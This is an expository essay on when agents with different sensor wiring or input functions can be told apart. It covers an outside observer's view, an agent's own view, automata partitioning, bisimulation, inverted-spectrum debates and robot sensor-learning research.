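Even with the notation fixed, people can mean different things by the phrase:

- Same stored value now. Both agents hold the same m at the moment of comparison. This means little unless they also share a program, because a stored 1 could record "the first cycle is over" in one robot and "a light has been on the right" in another.
- Same program. Both agents have the same M, u and e, whatever they currently hold in memory. Two chess computers fresh from the same factory still have the same program when they are in the middle of different games.
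- Same value at all later times. The agents' memories match now and go on matching at every later step.

The two agents in this section's question have the same program and the same stored value now, but their stored values usually won't stay the same. For example, suppose each robot has one bit of memory that starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when the robot first receives the input R. The robots still drive by the three-line program, which ignores the bit.

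| Light starts | Straight robot's inputs | Its bit afterwards | Crossed robot's inputs | Its bit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahead | E, E, E, … | 0 | E, E, E, … | 0 |
| left | L, E, E, … | 0 | R, E, E, … | 1 |
| behind | E, E, E, … | 0 | E, E, E, … | 0 |
| right | R, E, E, … | 1 | L, E, E, … | 0 |

The bits match forever if the light starts ahead or behind, but if it starts at the side, they differ after one cycle and never match again. If both bits are already 1 when compared, they match forever wherever the light is, because nothing can change them.

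In general, the stored values stay equal through a step if the two inputs are the same or if the update rule ignores the difference between them. If a robot stores a complete record of its inputs, its memory differs from its crossed twin's from the first differing input onward. The straight and crossed versions of the learning robot, which has separate counters for L, R and E, also stop matching the first time the light is at the side, because they update different sets of counters. The earlier one-bit robot's memory would always match its crossed twin's, because its bit changes to 1 after the first cycle whatever happens and so records nothing about the light.

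*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) defines an input by its effect on the agent's memory. Two states of the environment give the same sensor value if, for every memory state the agent might be in, they lead to the same probabilities for its next memory state. Suppose the memory has two possible values, the environment has three states, and the probabilities that the first memory value comes next are q, r and s in those three states. If q = r but s is different, the agent has two sensor values, one for the first two environmental states and one for the third. Two different inputs must therefore lead to different probabilities for the next memory state from at least one current memory state. So if two agents can be in any of the memory states and still never diverge, they aren't receiving different inputs in this sense.

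The definition doesn't suit every agent. The earlier one-bit robot turns left or right depending on the light, but the definition implies that it perceives nothing, because the light doesn't affect its memory. The definition works better for agents that act only on what they have stored, as in a Cartesian world model.

### Who is comparing?

"Can anyone tell them apart?" also depends on who is trying. In an early paper on robots and cognitive models, Clancey (1989), in *The frame of reference problem in cognitive modeling*, separates three things: the designer's preconceptions about what exists in the robot's world, the robot's actual interaction with its environment, and an observer's theories about patterns in the robot's behaviour. A designer and an observer can both compare agents, and so perhaps can the agent that takes part in the interaction. Two agents are indistinguishable to one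 of these parties if they give the same results in every test that the party is able to make. The parties have access to different things:

- An outside observer can watch the actions, and usually the room as well, but can't open the robot to read its memory or wiring. Some observers can only watch, while others can move the light and see what happens. An observer might also have a log of the signals passing in and out of the program and no view of the room, which is a different kind of evidence.
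- The agent itself has its current input and its internal state, which may or may not preserve its earlier inputs and actions. Some programs also receive the reinforcement value. The agent has no direct access to the state of the world or to its own input function, and it can't put itself next to its twin. It can only ask which of two input functions it has.
- A designer who knows the world has the whole specification: S, A, W, the program and both input functions. The designer can see at once that the input functions differ, and so has other things to ask, such as whether the difference affects what the agents' memories say about the world or how well the agents can do.

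The designer's view is also limited by what Clancey calls "preconceptions", because an input function is defined on S, and somebody had to choose S. In the robots' world, S records only the direction of the light. If one robot's sensors responded to red light and another's to both red and blue, and the lamp happened to be red, the two robots would have the same input function. To express the difference between them, the designer would have to add colour to the states in S.

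## Can an outside observer tell such agents apart by what they do?

The straight robot and the crossed robot are in identical rooms, with the light in the same direction from each. An observer can see where the light is and what each robot does, but not their wiring or memory.

| Light starts | Straight robot | Crossed robot | First difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ahead | forward, forward, forward, … | forward, forward, forward, … | never |
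| left | turn left, forward, forward, … | turn right, forward, forward, … | first action |
| behind | forward, forward, forward, … | forward, forward, forward, … | never |
| right | turn right, forward, forward, … | turn left, forward, forward, … | first action |

So whether the observer can distinguish the robots depends on where the light starts relative to them. If it starts at the side, one action is enough. If it starts ahead or behind, both robots keep driving forward. Their wiring still differs, but driving forward leaves the light in the same direction, so neither robot ever reaches a state in which the difference affects what it does. An observer who can move the light can still distinguish them by moving it to their left, which makes them turn opposite ways on the next cycle.

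A robot that turns left once and then drives forward could be a straight robot with the light on its left or a crossed robot with the light on its right. Both robots can produce the same three sequences of actions, so an observer can't tell from a log of actions which robot produced it unless the log also records where the light was.

### How long to watch

A difference can take longer to appear. Suppose both robots have a counter in memory that makes them go forward for two cycles, whatever they receive, before they start the three-line program. If the light is on the left, their first two actions match and the third differs. An observer who left after two cycles would wrongly conclude that the robots were the same.

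If the world and the memory are finite, the observer can safely stop watching after a finite number of cycles. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) describe a robot's "brain" and its surroundings as two systems joined by two maps, a sensor mapping and a policy. The sensor mapping is the input function, and here it belongs to neither system. The joined system receives no outside input, so its starting state determines everything it does afterwards. In the notation used so far, a pair (s, m) determines both the action e(m, I(s)) and the next pair. The agent and its world together are therefore an automaton with |S||M| states that outputs one action per cycle.

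To compare two agents, list the states of both automata together, which gives 2|S||M| states, and sort them into groups:

1. Put two states in the same group if they display the same action.
2. Split any group whose members lead to states in different groups.
3. Repeat step 2 until it splits nothing.

*Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Davide Sangiorgi, who traces the method to papers by Huffman in 1954 and Moore in 1956.

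If step 1 is the first round and each pass through step 2 is another, then after k rounds two states share a group exactly when their next k actions agree. Once a round splits no group, no later round will split one, because it would apply the same test to the same groups.

If every state displays the same action, the agents never differ. Otherwise the first round produces at least two groups, and each later round that splits any group adds at least one more. There can't be more groups than states, so the splitting ends by round 2|S||M| − 1. Two agents that agree over their first 2|S||M| − 1 actions therefore agree forever.

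The light can be in four directions, and the straight and crossed robots have one memory state each, so the limit is 7 actions. For the robots with the counter, which has three values, the limit is 23.

These limits are higher than the original pair needs. The first round sorts its states into three groups. The first group contains the four "forward" states, in which either robot has the light ahead or behind. The second contains the straight robot with the light on its left and the crossed robot with the light on its right. The third contains the straight robot with the light on its right and the crossed robot with the light on its left. The second round doesn't split any of these groups, because every state leads to a "forward" state. The observer therefore can't learn anything more from actions after the first.

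The limit is only useful to an observer who knows how much memory the robots have, because a counter could delay the program for a million cycles. Without an upper bound on |M|, the observer may be able to prove that two robots differ but can never prove that they are the same. Noise also makes the test harder. Sakcak and colleagues allow for random disturbances in the sensor and in the world, and an observer of such a system would have to compare how often each action occurs over many runs.

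The test also assumes that the observer sees the true state of the world, but a person watching the robots sees it through an input function too. *Conscious agent networks* (Fields, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) models agents by their perceptions, decisions and actions. It calls the view from outside an "as if" conceit, because a theorist can only build a formal model of an agent and ask how it would behave.

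### Tests that change the thing tested

An observer who moves the light is running an experiment on the robot. Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, studied this situation in general terms ("Gedanken-experiments" are thought experiments). The experimenter has a sealed machine, feeds it inputs and reads its outputs. One of Moore's examples has four states:

| State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
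|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For any two of these states, some experiment distinguishes them. State 4 can be identified immediately because its output differs from that of the others. Input 0 distinguishes state 2 from states 1 and 3, because it leads to state 4 from states 1 and 3 but not from state 2. Input 1 distinguishes state 1 from state 3, because only state 3 goes to state 4.

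Yet no single experiment on one machine can always identify that machine's starting state. If the first input is 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and no later input can reveal which of them the machine started in. If the first input is 1, the same happens with states 1 and 2, which both lead to state 3. The experimenter would need a second machine in the same starting state, or a way to reset the first.

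Finding the machine's present state is easier than finding its original one. The experimenter gives one input of 0 and compares the outputs before and after it. If the outputs are 1 then 0, the machine is now in state 2. If they are 0 then 1, it is in state 4, and if they are 0 then 0, it is in state 1. The experimenter may still not know the original state.

The same thing can happen with a robot's wiring. Suppose a robot turns left on L, goes forward on E and shuts down permanently on R, and its three labels could be wired to the three classes of its sensor partition in any of the six possible ways. For any two wirings, some position of the light makes the robot act differently. But wherever the observer puts the light first, two of the six wirings produce R and shut the robot down. Those two wirings still differ, but the robot's memory now keeps it shut down whatever the input, so no further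 test can tell them apart.

### Changing the labels and the program together

The repaired robot's edited program makes up for its crossed wires, so the robot drives exactly like the straight one. This is an instance of a general result about relabelling.

Let σ be any one-to-one renaming of the inputs in Y, and let σ⁻¹ be the renaming that undoes it. Start with an agent that has input function I and behaviour B, and build a second agent with

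I′(s) = σ(I(s)) and B′(y(0), …, y(t)) = B(σ⁻¹(y(0)), …, σ⁻¹(y(t))).

If the two agents' worlds start in the same state, the agents take the same action on every cycle. The proof is by induction. Suppose their worlds have matched up to time t, as they do at time 0. Every input the second agent has received is then σ of the corresponding input to the first. B′ undoes σ and applies B, so both agents take the same action. The transition function W therefore receives the same state and action in both worlds, so they also match at time t + 1.

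The result also holds for agents with memory. If the update rule u and the action rule e both undo σ before they use the input, the two agents' internal states also match on every cycle. Three inputs can be renamed in six ways (counting the one that changes nothing), so no observer of the room could tell apart the six robots with these different wirings and programs.

Behaviour therefore fixes only the composite of I and B, which is the rule that takes the states of the world so far and gives the next action:

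C(s(0), …, s(t)) = B(I(s(0)), …, I(s(t))).

An observer who can move the light can learn C for sequences of any length, given enough fresh starts, while one who only watches learns C just for the sequences that occur. Neither observer can determine I and B individually from C.

C does contain some information about I, because it shows the minimum that an agent's sensors must distinguish. If two directions of the light lead to different actions after the same past, the sensors must give different inputs for them. The straight robot's observer can therefore conclude that its sensors distinguish left, right and ahead from one another. But the observer can't conclude that the sensors give the same input for ahead and behind, because a robot with a separate input for each of the four directions, and a program that goes forward for both ahead and behind, would have the same C.

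Someone who already knows the program is in a much better position. The three-line program has a different action for each input, so each action reveals the input that caused it, and moving the light through all four directions reveals the whole of I. Without the program, a robot that turns away from the light could have crossed wires or an unhelpful programmer. The original question stipulates that the two agents have the same program, and behaviour alone can't establish this. (Whether the robot itself could discover its wiring is a separate problem.)

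### Inverted colours

Philosophers have long debated a version of this problem about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* traces it to John Locke, who imagined in 1689 that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and they would sort flowers equally well. Locke thought nobody could ever know of the difference.

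He was probably wrong about ordinary human vision. Suppose the inversion swaps each hue for the one opposite it on the colour circle. Yellows reach their greatest intensity at lighter shades than blues do, so a person with inverted colours would judge the most intense "blues" to be lighter than the most intense "yellows". People can also distinguish more steps between blue and red than between yellow and green, so the inversion would have to map several bluish reds to the same yellowish green. Such a mapping isn't one-to-one, so it isn't a relabelling, and the person would fail to distinguish some colours that other people can.

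Smaller differences of this kind do exist between people. The encyclopedia cites a 1968 experiment in which 50 people with normal colour vision chose the green that looked neither bluish nor yellowish to them, and their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. Differences in the lens of the eye and in the pigments of its light receptors contribute to such variation, which an experimenter can detect.

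*The scrambling theorem* (2006), by the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, proves that undetectable inversions of colour experience, and one-to-one scramblings of it in general, are nevertheless logically possible, whether or not colour space is symmetrical. The relabelling result helps show why symmetry wouldn't matter. The person who judges "blues" to be too light is like the crossed robot, whose inputs have changed but whose other parts have not. If everything that depends on the experiences also changes to undo the scrambling, as in the repaired robot, every judgement and action stays the same, however irregular the colour space.

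Hoffman argues against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. He argues that if experiences can change while all these relations stay the same, experiences can't be identical to the relations. He allows that functional relations might cause experiences, but says functionalists must then provide a causal theory with precise numbers and novel predictions.

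The philosophers Alex Byrne and David Hilbert responded with a commentary, which a University of Notre Dame reading list gives as *Hoffman's "proof" of the possibility of spectrum inversion*. Kalderon and Hilbert had already argued in *Color and the Inverted Spectrum* (2000) that every existing version of the inverted spectrum argument is unsound and that any possible version must be too.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Byrne raises a difficulty for any argument that moves from a coherent description to a real possibility. Nobody can rule out by pure thought that gold has an atomic number other than 79, but gold's atomic number is necessarily 79. Byrne adds that if coherence were enough, functionalists would face a simpler problem than inverted colours. A "zombie", which has all of a person's functional organisation but no experience, also seems coherent, and its possibility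 would refute functionalism.

A functionalist can accept that the labels in a model of experience may be permuted, and reply that the permuted model describes the same person in a different notation. This looks like a serious difficulty for Hoffman's conclusion, though not for his mathematics. The same reply doesn't work for the robots, because L and R are physical signals, and a mechanic can open the repaired robot and find the crossed wires. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether experiences have any comparable identity apart from their causal role.

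Hoffman answered his critics in the same journal in 2006, in a piece that UC Irvine's *Downloadable Publications* lists as *The Scrambling Theorem unscrambled*. In a later essay, *Consciousness and the Interface Theory of Perception*, he models perception as a function from states of the world to perceptual states, in other words, an input function. He still maintains there that a theorem rules out identifying conscious experiences with functional properties of the brain.

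### The same agent in every environment

An observer in a room compares two agents in one world, whereas *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) compares them across all deterministic POMDPs. In the paper, an agent consists of a policy π, which maps the memory state to an action, and an update U, which maps the memory state, action and resulting observation to the next memory state. In each round, the agent acts first, then the environment returns an observation, a reward and its own new state, and the agent updates its memory.

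Wilson counts two agents with the same set of memory states as equivalent if one round produces the same new memory state, new environment state and reward for both. This must hold for every deterministic POMDP and every starting pair of memory state and environment state. Equivalent agents must therefore choose the same action in every memory state and move to the same new memory state after every observation that might follow.

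Two programs may differ only in what they would store after an action they never take. For example, if a robot always turns left in a certain memory state, it never uses the part of its update rule that covers going forward from that state. Programs that differ only in that part are the same agent.

Wilson's theorem matches these classes of equivalent agents one to one with "one-input process functions". Physicists use process functions to describe, among other things, loops in time that don't produce paradoxes. In this setting, a process function w takes a memory state m and an observation o, and returns a new memory state and an action. It has to satisfy a consistency condition. Let g be any rule by which an environment might answer actions with observations, and write w_A for the action that w returns. Then for every m, the equation

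o = g(w_A(m, o))

must have exactly one solution.

The condition prevents the action from depending on the observation that comes after it, which this setup would otherwise seem to allow. Suppose that, for some m, observation o₁ led to action a₁ and observation o₂ led to a different action a₂. An environment could then return o₁ after a₁ and o₂ after a₂, and the equation would have two solutions. So the action can depend only on m. The map from m to the action is therefore a policy, and the rest of w is a memory update.

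In the other direction, an agent gives the process function

w(m, o) = (U(m, π(m), o), π(m)).

This formula includes only π(m), the action the agent actually takes, so the unused parts of U do not affect the result. The theorem therefore matches process functions with classes of agents instead of individual programs. Converting a program into a process function and back can produce a different program, but always an equivalent one.

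As with other POMDPs, rewiring a robot's sensors doesn't change the agent. And as in a Cartesian world model, the robot acts on a stored copy of its input. The straight and crossed robots do the same thing with a stored L, but the repaired robot turns the other way. Wilson's verdicts are therefore the opposite of the observer's:

| Pair | Observer in the room | Wilson's equivalence |
|---|---|---|
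| straight and crossed | different, if the light starts at the side | same agent |
| straight and repaired | never different | different agents |

The observer sees each program run only with its actual sensors. Wilson's definition covers how each program behaves with every possible observation function. One of these is ordinary wiring, with which the repaired robot's program would turn away from the light.

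Wilson calls the relation behavioural equivalence, but it also compares memories, which an outside observer can't see. Suppose two robots always act alike, but one sets a memory bit that its program never uses when it receives R. No outside observer could tell the robots apart in any world, and they are the same agent by the definition that Abel, Precup and colleagues use. For Wilson they are different agents, because receiving R can leave them with different memories.

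## Can an agent find out from the inside how it receives its inputs?

An agent can't inspect its own input function, so it has to learn about it by acting and seeing which inputs follow. There are some facts about the function that it can never learn, even with unlimited time and memory and the best possible program.

### Environments that give the same readings

Weinstein and LaValle (2024), in *Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots*, ask when a robot can tell which of two environments it is in. They describe an environment by a tuple (X, x₀, h, p):

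- X is the space of possible states, and x₀ is the state in which the robot starts.
- h is the sensor mapping, which gives a reading for each state. It is the input function I under another name.
- p is the path action. It takes a control signal, meaning everything the robot has told its motors to do so far, and gives the state in which the robot ends up.

Time is continuous in their model. In the light-seeking robots' world, time moves in steps, so p would start from the initial state and apply W once for each action.

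Weinstein and LaValle put the sensor mapping h in the environment, as Hutter does. They compare only environments that share the same control signals and the same set of possible readings. Their analysis still covers crossed wires, because these change h without changing the set of readings.

Two environments are indistinguishable if every control signal, however long, produces the same readings in both. Weinstein and LaValle prove that this holds exactly when

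h(p(u)) = h′(p′(u)) for every control signal u.

The formula includes only the reading at the end of each signal. This is enough because every moment during a long signal is also the end of a shorter one.

So the agent can learn only the composite of h and p. Even if it knows its own program, it can't separate its sensors from the world they respond to. Similarly, an outside observer can learn only the composite of the input function and the program from the agent's behaviour.

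Weinstein and LaValle's first example is a circle and a line. Suppose a robot drives around a circular corridor with a radius of one metre, always at the same speed, either forward or backward. The corridor has one red door. Now unroll the corridor into an endless straight one, with a red door every 2π metres. Whatever the robot does, it passes red doors at the same moments in both corridors. The same construction works for any sensor on the circle: let h′ at distance t along the line be whatever h is at angle t on the circle. No sensor can therefore rule out the line. (A line with only one red door is a different matter. Its readings differ from the circle's once the robot has completed a lap.)

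The map that wraps the line around the circle is a covering map. A covering map sends one space onto another so that small patches match without tearing or folding, although many separate patches of the first may land on the same patch of the second. Weinstein and LaValle prove that if X′ covers X, one can always give X′ a sensor mapping and a path action that make it indistinguishable from X. They assume the robot can reach every state in X and that any control signal can be continuously deformed into any other.

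The proof first constructs p′, using the fact that every path in X lifts to exactly one path in X′ from the chosen starting point, just as every drive around the circle corresponds to one drive along the line. It then defines h′ as the covering map f from X′ to X followed by h. Since f(p′(u)) = p(u), it follows that h′(p′(u)) = h(f(p′(u))) = h(p(u)).

Engineers call the practical version of this the loop closure problem. A robot mapping a building has to recognise when it has returned to a place it has already visited. People can also miss such a return. In a technique called redirected walking, someone in a virtual reality headset walks in circles while believing they are walking straight ahead.

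One remedy is to let the robot drop a pebble. If it finds the pebble again after driving on, the corridor is probably a loop. Weinstein and LaValle leave open whether their theory can handle pebbles elegantly, though they expect even one pebble to narrow down the possible worlds considerably. It wouldn't narrow them down to a single world, because the corridor could also be a very strange straight one where dropping a pebble makes copies appear every 2π metres.

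The covering theorem allows a free choice of h′, which matters for a robot that is unsure of its sensors. Weinstein and LaValle consider a sensor that reports only the directions in which the distance to the nearest wall jumps, as it does at the edge of a doorway. They draw three floor plans, A, B and C, where B and C both cover A. The sensor can't distinguish A from B, but C has a corner from which it reports four jumps, which it never does in A. A robot that knows it has this sensor can therefore rule out A when it reaches that corner. A robot that doesn't know what its sensor measures can't use the same argument, because the theorem guarantees that some other sensor mapping on C would produce exactly the readings of A.

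### The light on the opposite side

Some indistinguishable environments have no covering map between them. A robot on the surface of a cylinder may get the same readings as a robot on a circle if its sensor doesn't measure height. The cylinder doesn't cover the circle, because a patch of surface can't match a piece of a curve.

For a complete criterion, Weinstein and LaValle use bisimulation, an idea from computer science. A bisimulation is a list of pairs of states, one from each environment, with three properties:

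1. The two starting states form a pair.
2. The two states in any pair give the same reading.
3. Any control signal takes the two states in a pair to two states that also form a pair.

They prove that two environments are indistinguishable if and only if a bisimulation exists between them (assuming that p is defined from every state and that the robot can follow any control signal with any other). If a bisimulation exists, the robots' states always form one of its pairs, so they always give the same reading. If the environments are indistinguishable, pairing the states that the robots reach by the same control signal gives a list with all three properties of a bisimulation.

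The straight and crossed robots have a bisimulation with only four pairs. Pair each direction of the light for the straight robot with the opposite direction for the crossed robot:

| Light for straight / crossed robot | Input to both | after turn left | after turn right | after forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahead / behind | E | right / left | left / right | ahead / behind |
| left / right | L | ahead / behind | behind / ahead | left / right |
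| behind / ahead | E | left / right | right / left | behind / ahead |
| right / left | R | behind / ahead | ahead / behind | right / left |

The second column follows from the two robots' wiring, and the last three from the transition function W. In every row the robots receive the same input, and after every action the light is again in opposite directions for the two robots. By induction, if the light starts in opposite directions for the crossed and straight robots, both receive the same inputs under every sequence of actions.

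This works because moving the light to the opposite side, like swapping the wires, exchanges L and R and leaves E unchanged. Moving the light also doesn't affect how its direction changes when the robot turns.

Suppose a robot running the three-line program receives R, turns right, and receives E from then on. Either its wires are straight and it is driving toward the light, or they are crossed and it is driving away. A cleverer program would not help, because the robot would receive the same inputs in both cases whatever program it ran. A robot that received reinforcement as a signal could tell the cases apart, because reinforcement is +1 in one and −1 in the other.

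An outside observer avoids this problem by seeing where the light is, but the robots get information about the light only through the wires in question.

### Different sensors or a different world

The half turn is one case of a more general trade between sensors and worlds. Let φ be any one-to-one map from the set of world states S to itself, and replace the input function and the transition function with

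I′(s) = I(φ(s)) and W′(s, a) = φ⁻¹(W(φ(s), a)).

An agent with the new pair, starting in φ⁻¹(s₀), receives the same inputs as an agent with the old pair starting in s₀. This is because φ maps the new world's state to the old world's state at every step, and I′ applies φ before it reads the state. So if an agent can explain its inputs by different sensors, it can also explain them by a different world.

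For the half turn, W′ equals W, so the light-seeking robot can't identify its wiring even if it knows exactly how the world works. If φ exchanges only left and right, W′ is W with the two turning actions exchanged, which is equivalent to crossing the motor wires. A robot with both its sensor wires and its motor wires crossed therefore has the same history as the straight robot with the light mirrored. By the same reasoning, a robot with only its sensors crossed has the same history as a robot with only its motors crossed.

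Better sensors remove some of this ambiguity. Suppose the robot received F when the light was ahead and B when it was behind, instead of E for both. The half turn would no longer preserve the inputs. If the robot received F and then tried to turn left, its next input would be L if only its sensor wires or only its motor wires were crossed, and R if both sets or neither were crossed. The robot could therefore tell whether exactly one set was crossed, but not which one.

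Outside knowledge can help too. Suppose the original robot, which receives E whether the light is ahead or behind, knows that its motors work. Its sensor wires are equally likely to be straight or crossed, and the light starts ahead with probability 0.9 and behind with probability 0.1. The robot receives E, turns left and receives L. Either the wires are straight and the light was behind (probability 0.05), or the wires are crossed and the light was ahead (0.45). The wires are therefore crossed with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. No later input can change this probability, so the robot's confidence about its wires is exactly as reliable as its original information about the light.

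Weinstein and LaValle give a less symmetrical example in which the sensor's sign flips between two environments. The space is a flat triangle joined at one corner to a line segment. In the first environment the robot reads −1 on the triangle, 1 on the segment and 0 at the join, and in the second it reads 1 on the triangle and −1 on the segment. They point out that some choices of path actions make the two environments indistinguishable even though the robot can reach every state. With those actions, the robot can't find out whether a reading of 1 comes from the one-dimensional segment or the two-dimensional triangle.

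### Sorting out unknown sensors

An agent can still learn a great deal about its inputs. Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, gave a learning program control of a simulated robot without specifying what any sensor measured or what any motor signal did. The program started with only the information that it received 29 numbers, that it could send two, and that nothing changed when it sent zeros.

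The robot was in a room of 6 by 4 metres with walls and obstacles. The first 24 numbers came from a ring of distance sensors, one of which was broken and always gave 0.2. One number was the battery voltage, and the other four came from a compass. The two motor signals set the speeds of the left and right treads.

For five minutes the program sent random motor signals, choosing new ones every second, and recorded 3,000 observations. It then compared every pair of sensors by the average difference between their values at the same moment and by how much their distributions of values differed. It counted two sensors as similar if, on both measures, the distance between them was less than twice the distance from each to its nearest neighbour. Finally, it merged chains of similar sensors into groups, so sensors on opposite sides of the ring could end up in the same group.

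The program put the 23 working distance sensors in one group with nothing else in it. It left the broken sensor, the battery and each of the four compass signals ungrouped, so it didn't detect that the compass signals belonged together.

The program worked out the layout of the group by treating the average difference between two sensors' readings as a physical distance and looking for positions that fitted all the distances. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. The positions formed a ring, with the sensors in the right order and a gap where the broken one should have been. Pierce and Kuipers repeated the experiment with a simulated camera above a photograph of the Oregon coast, and the program recovered the camera's 5-by-5 grid of light sensors.

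The program could then learn what its motors did. It tried a range of motor signals many times in different places and measured how each one moved patterns across the ring on average. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduced these motions to a few basic ones. This gave the program one control for rotating and one for advancing, instead of two tread controls whose effects it didn't know.

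A program that works out which of its sensors are neighbours has learned something about its input function. The method doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so it would still work if someone plugged the cables in at random. But a ring of sensors and its mirror image have the same distances between every pair of sensors, so the distances don't show which way round the ring runs. The motor experiments relate the ring to the treads, but they don't settle the direction either, because a robot with both mirrored would get matching results.

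The method also assumes that neighbouring sensors give similar values most of the time, that the readings change roughly in proportion to the motor signals, and that nothing moves except the robot. The simulated sensors had no noise. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later described the 1997 work as solving "a very restricted version" of the problem and set out to extend it to physical robots.

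### Counting the dimensions of space

Other researchers look for facts that don't depend on how the sensors code their inputs. This approach goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who asked in 1895 how a brain with access only to its nerve signals could arrive at geometry. He answered that an agent can cancel the sensory effects of some outside changes by moving. If an object shifts to the right and the eye follows it, the image on the retina returns to what it was. An agent can learn about the space it moves in from the changes it can cancel this way.

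Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turned this into a procedure by which a simulated organism with arbitrary input and output connections could work out the dimension of its space. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, explain the procedure with three counts:

- m is the number of independent ways in which the inputs can change when only the agent moves.
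- e is the number when only the environment moves.
- b is the number when both move.

If the agent's movements and the environment's movements affected the inputs in entirely separate ways, b would equal m + e. Any change that either of them could produce appears in both m and e but only once in b. The number of such shared changes is therefore

d = m + e − b.

These are the changes that the agent can cancel by moving. For an organism that can move its head freely in ordinary space, d should be 6, because a rigid object can move in three directions and rotate about three axes.

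In a second paper, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues made the method more robust and tested it on a simulated rat's head. The rat had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers. They mixed these 90 signals at random into 300 inputs. The rat's 300 outputs controlled 16 properties of the head and eyes, also through a random mixture. The environment consisted of nine light sources that could move in three dimensions.

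The algorithm found m = 14. This is two fewer than 16 because, in each eye, opening the pupil and opening the eyelid have the same effect on the total light. It found e = 27, three for each light source, and b = 35. So d = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the correct value. The algorithm also found motor commands for the six movements. These commands moved the head as a rigid body, whereas random commands made the head, eyes and eyelids move in an uncoordinated way. Each command it found produced an arbitrary mixture of shifting and turning, and the simulation didn't include the further step needed to separate the two.

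Philipona and colleagues prove why the random mixing does no harm. Some rearrangements of the joint states of body and environment leave every input unchanged. Two sets of sensors have the same collection of such rearrangements if and only if a one-to-one recoding turns the inputs of one into the inputs of the other. The only information that survives every recoding is therefore which situations give the same input, much like the sensor partition. The straight and crossed robots' inputs differ by such a recoding, so a method that is immune to recoding can't detect crossed wires. The same immunity is why the method works on an unknown body.

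An agent also can't always tell from the dimension alone how its body moves. Laflaquière and colleagues simulated a head that could turn but not travel, with two eyes and three lights that moved on a sphere around it. The correct counts are m = 9, e = 6 and b = 12, so d = 3. A body that slides and turns on a flat floor would also give d = 3, because it has two directions of travel and one rotation. To tell these cases apart, an agent would have to study how movements combine. For example, two slides across the floor have the same result in either order, but two turns of the head about different axes generally don't.

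They also found that the original method worked well when no movement exceeded a millionth of a degree, but became less reliable as movements grew, because the inputs no longer changed in proportion to the movements. A standard method for curved data did worse, never getting m or b right and getting e right only about 40% of the time. They traced the failure to data that were stretched much further in some directions than in others, and proposed that the agent adjust its movements to spread the data more evenly. *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction* continues this work for agents without a fixed base, and separates what the agent knows from what an observer knows.

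### Building a copy of the world

In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) have a more ambitious aim, which is to find conditions under which an agent's internal states end up mirroring the whole environment. They work with deterministic worlds that change in steps. Their central condition is that the agent is "surpriseless", meaning that no two sequences of actions lead it from its starting point to the same internal state but to different readings. The condition involves only internal states and readings, so it doesn't require a view from outside. Checking it completely would be difficult, because there are infinitely many sequences and each has to begin from the same starting state.

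They prove that lack of surprise is equivalent to a bisimulation between the agent's internal states and the states of the world. (The theorem assumes that agent and world together can get from any joint state to any other, but the proof needs only that the agent can reach each of its internal states.) The result is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that simply records every action it takes is surpriseless. No two sequences of actions produce the same record, so the agent's memory is bisimilar to the world even though it contains only a list of its own actions.

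An exact copy requires the agent to merge records wherever it can. In principle, it could list every finite sequence of actions and group the sequences by the reading they end in. It could then keep splitting any group in which the same further action takes two members to different groups, as in Huffman and Moore's method for automata.

The groups become the agent's internal states. If every state of the world is reachable from every other, and no two states give the same readings under all future actions, these internal states form an exact copy of the world, with the same transitions.

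Weinstein and colleagues then identify a simple kind of sensor that is good enough. A sensor mapping is "pointed" if at least one reading comes from only one state. Besides a pointed sensor, the agent needs a world in which it can get from any state to any other, and in which an action never takes two different states to a third. (An action may take one state to another that it leaves unchanged, as when a robot pushes against a wall.)

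For example, suppose an agent can step clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring of four places, one green and three white. The white places look alike, but a clockwise step leads to green from one, an anticlockwise step leads to green from another, and neither step does from the third. The agent can therefore tell all four places apart, although its sensor reports only two colours.

The general proof uses the same idea. Any two different states each have a shortest route to the special state. If one route is shorter, following it from both states brings only one of them to the special state. If the routes are equally long, following either one from both states also brings only one of them there. The two can't merge on the way, because the last condition allows a merger only when an action leaves one of the two states unchanged, and a shortest route contains no such wasted step.

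One of their examples is a robot arm with three joints, each of which turns in steps of one degree. The arm has no camera or touch sensor. It receives a click in one position and nothing in any other. Without obstacles it has 360³, or about 47 million, positions, and the theorem implies that the click is enough in principle to build a copy of all of them. Weinstein and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure isn't computationally feasible, that perfect freedom from surprise is unrealistic, and that most applications don't need an exact copy. *Robot Brains and Information Spaces*, a page on LaValle's website, notes that the ideal internal representation for most tasks is far less than a perfect map.

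The agent also can't tell from its history whether its sensor is pointed. In the ring of four places, four clockwise steps belong to the same group as no steps, so the agent's model closes into a ring. But an endless line with a green place at every fourth position would give the same readings. The sensor is pointed on the ring but not on the line, where green comes from infinitely many places. The agent has found the smallest world that fits its history, but whether that world is a copy of its actual one depends on whether the sensor is pointed.

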